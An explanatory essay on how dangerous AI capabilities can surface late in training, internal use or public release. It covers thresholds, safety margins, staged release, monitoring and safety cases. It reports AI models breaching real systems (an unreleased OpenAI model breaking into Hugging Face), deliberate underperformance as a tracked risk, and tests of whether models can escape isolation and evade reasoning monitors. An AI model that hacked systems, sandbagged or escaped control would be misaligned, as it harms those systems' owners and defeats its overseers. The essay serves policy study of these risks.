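
A large model can take months to train, and it may gain a dangerous ability partway through. Anderljung and colleagues worry that such an ability could spread or grow stronger before anyone tests the finished model. Models can also do harm before release. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Rules that apply only from release would have come too late for this breach. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

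The developer's staff are usually the next to use a model. They may discover an ability, or a strange gap in one, as OpenAI's researchers did when GPT-6 Astra performed poorly on safety research. But they also give the model real work, often with more access than it had in a sealed test environment. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Outsiders may not know that these systems exist or what they can do.

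At release, the number of people trying things rises enormously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company must "deploy it to a million people" before it discovers some of a model's abilities, in a remark that Anderljung and colleagues quote. A simple calculation supports him. If one user in 10,000 would stumble on a particular ability, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

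1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an ability, the chance that at least one of 100 testers finds it is about 1%. With 10,000 users the chance is 63%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%. A careful team of testers can therefore easily miss something that the public finds within days. By then, people who want to misuse the ability also have access to it.

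A model can also become more capable after release, through better prompts, new tools or fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues note that a model can do better by using more computing power when it answers. This weakens rules that apply only above a certain amount of *training* computation, because that amount stays the same when a model improves in this way.

If someone discovers a dangerous ability after a model is released, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access, provided it still controls the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can warn people about the ability but can't recall the model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them online in violation of the terms of access, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. Hosting sites can delete their own copies, but not the copies that people have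 already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards by further training.

Closed models give some warning of what open models will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. A developer about to publish weights can therefore check for abilities that users have already found in closed models of similar strength. This check won't reveal abilities that nobody has found yet.

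### Capability thresholds with a safety margin

The main response has been to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of these frameworks were built around such thresholds. The table gives Bengio and colleagues' summary of what three of the frameworks covered at the end of that year.

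| Framework | Risks covered | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations "under assessment" | AI Safety Levels 1 to 3, with higher levels still undefined |
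| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | the same four kinds of weapon, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | critical capability levels, with early warning tests and "alert thresholds" |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

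Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are an example of a safety margin. If a company acts only when a test shows that a model has reached the dangerous level, it may act too late, because the ability can grow between tests. How large the margin must be depends on the speed of progress. If an ability doubles every d months and the company tests every t months, it can grow between tests by a factor of

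2^(t/d)

AISI estimated in February 2026 that capabilities on security tasks double every 4.7 months, which means they grow 2.4-fold in six months. A company that tests twice a year should therefore set its warning threshold at about 41% of the dangerous level. Under AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, 59% would have been enough. The threshold should be lower still to allow for errors in the test and for better prompts that people find later.

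Developers also leave a second kind of margin, for doubt about test results. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in early tests that "we cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by restricting the model's access to networks and tools, strengthening the protection of its weights and pausing any work with Astra that did not meet the stricter rules. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, Astra would have spent about three more weeks under weaker protection. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological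 weapons.

Margins help with an abrupt ability if it grows quickly from a level that tests can already measure, but they work badly if it starts near zero, as exploit writing did. On Anthropic's Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.6 would not have set off an alarm placed at 41% of Claude Mythos Preview's score, or even one at 5%.

A safety margin doesn't help with an ability that isn't on the list of tracked risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable", and nobody can measure a risk they haven't thought of. The framework also has "Research Categories" for risks that don't yet meet these criteria, including deliberate underperformance, self-replication, and nuclear and radiological risks. This lets OpenAI list a risk before it has a good test for it, but only if someone already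 suspects that the risk exists.

Anthropic's list had a gap that soon mattered. Version 2.2 of its policy listed cyber operations only as under assessment, and in April 2026 the company restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. Anthropic could make that decision without a formal threshold because it had run security tests anyway. The risks that Bengio and colleagues list for 12 companies' frameworks do not include identifying who wrote an anonymous text.

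### Repeated tests and outside assessors

Developers can test more often instead of leaving a larger margin, since less can change between tests. Anderljung and colleagues recommended testing during training and immediately after it, and many companies have adopted the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists tests before deployment, during training and after deployment among the features that company policies share. It also lists the intention to test in a way that "does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model". This is sensible, but hard to enforce without a standard for how much elicitation effort is enough.

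OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's current practice. A model moves from research in an isolated environment to use by employees, and then to release. Each move requires a safety review, which covers the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting the company's safety standards required more time.

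Repeated testing mainly helps detect abilities that appear abruptly. It can reveal an untargeted ability only if a test happens to cover it, so developers also ask teams of people to explore a model freely and look for problems. Bengio and colleagues warn against being reassured when these teams find nothing, because they often miss flaws, especially when they have little time or access.

OpenAI has agreed to give outside assessors much more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work with its internal models and can get intermediate versions, source code and training data when a study needs them. OpenAI says this will help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. With this access, assessors could also determine whether an ability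 was untargeted, which outsiders have rarely been able to do for a commercial model. The usefulness of the access will depend on how much the assessors may publish.

### Staged release

Anderljung and colleagues proposed four levels of release, including one for models whose abilities remain uncertain:

| Result of the assessment | Release |
|---|---|
| Severe risk very unlikely, even with later improvements | no extra restrictions |
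| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | limits on who can receive the weights, and close monitoring, for example for 12 months |
| Some dangerous uses and some safe ones | safeguards such as identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and bans on certain uses |
| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably reduce | no release, and possibly deletion |

The second level directly addresses abilities that are found late. It gives users time to discover what the model can do while the developer can still change its plans, and the developer can lift the restrictions if nothing serious turns up. A developer can get some of the same benefit by giving outsiders access through its own servers before publishing the weights.

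The mix of people who get early access matters as much as their number. The companies that received Mythos Preview were looking for flaws in their software, so they were well placed to learn more about its hacking skill but had little reason to ask it who wrote an anonymous book review. A more varied group would find more kinds of ability but would be harder to vet.

Anderljung and colleagues also propose avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation of models to the next. Smaller steps would give developers more chances to notice a change. However, developers can only control how much they increase inputs such as computing power, and a modest increase can still produce a big change in one skill.

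### Monitoring and incident reports

Governments have begun to require companies to monitor models after release. The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how companies can meet them. According to Bengio and colleagues, the code covers evaluating the most advanced models, assessing and reducing risks, information security, and reporting serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. California's SB 53 requires companies to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents.

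OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it complies with both. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under the EU rules, the company must consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk. Updating reports this way comes closer to dealing with how models improve in use than a single test before release does. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also notes that, unlike these legal duties, the company's own Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a fixed amount of training computation.

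Monitoring and incident reports are meant to catch abilities that are discovered late, whether or not anyone designed the training to produce them. Their weakness is that a report usually follows an incident. They also depend on somebody noticing the problem and having a reason to report it. If an employer used a chat model to find out which worker had written an anonymous complaint, the worker and the developer might never learn how the worker was identified. Some laws therefore protect employees of AI companies who disclose risks, though these employees can only report the risks they know about.

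Monitoring also takes considerable computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Companies commonly use one language model to check another's actions and written reasoning, so the same amount of computing provides less protection as that reasoning reveals less.

### Written safety cases

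Under an if-then rule, a developer can continue until someone finds evidence of danger. If a *safety case* is required, the developer can continue only after making a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" is one reason they are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation. By November, OpenAI was counting safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

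Safety cases can in principle cover untargeted, abrupt and unnoticed abilities alike, because they can be made without naming the abilities. If a model has no internet connection and can't reach other systems, its unknown skills can do little harm outside. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

The argument fails if one of the unknown skills is escaping from such an environment. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face breach not to rely on isolation alone, and testing whether current models can escape can't prove that future models will fail to. Isolation also doesn't help once the public is using the model. A safety case for release has to rest on what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the safeguards work, and unexpected abilities make all of these uncertain.

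Someone must also judge whether the case is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. They add that company frameworks, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, typically don't set numerical limits on acceptable risk.

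### Can fear of the unknown justify any restriction?

No amount of testing can prove that a model has no dangerous ability. A critic can therefore object that the argument from unexpected abilities seems to apply to every model, including small ones and ones with five years of harmless use. A regulator who accepted the argument without limits could ban any model, and the developer could never produce the evidence needed to lift the ban.

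Anderljung and colleagues share part of this worry, writing that early regulation could lock in poor rules, burden safety research, and strengthen the large companies that can best afford to comply. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

The best reply is that uncertainty comes in degrees and that evidence can reduce it. Five years of wide use is good evidence about a model, since many people have tried many things with it, although new tools can still change the picture. A model much stronger than any before it has no such record. Rules can reflect this in several ways:

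- **A time limit.** Under the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, extra restrictions on an uncertain model could end after a year of monitoring without clear evidence of severe risk.
- **A comparison.** They would count an ability as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could already do. Bengio and colleagues caution that many small increases can add up to a large one.
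- **Regular revision.** Technical experts would help update the requirements as tests improve, so that a poor threshold doesn't stay in force for years.

This answers the strongest version of the objection, but not the practical one. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to remove a restriction, and regulators may keep it only because removing it feels risky.

Revision also creates a problem when companies write their own rules. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached thresholds it had first set out in 2023. The company described the changes as a tightening, and they came with paused training and stricter security. But a company under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to raise a threshold to avoid crossing it. OpenAI has also proposed limits shared across the industry, partly based on perplexity, that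 could change as confidence in safety methods improves, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Such changes could make the limits more accurate or merely weaker, depending on who judges the evidence and whether anyone outside the companies can see it.
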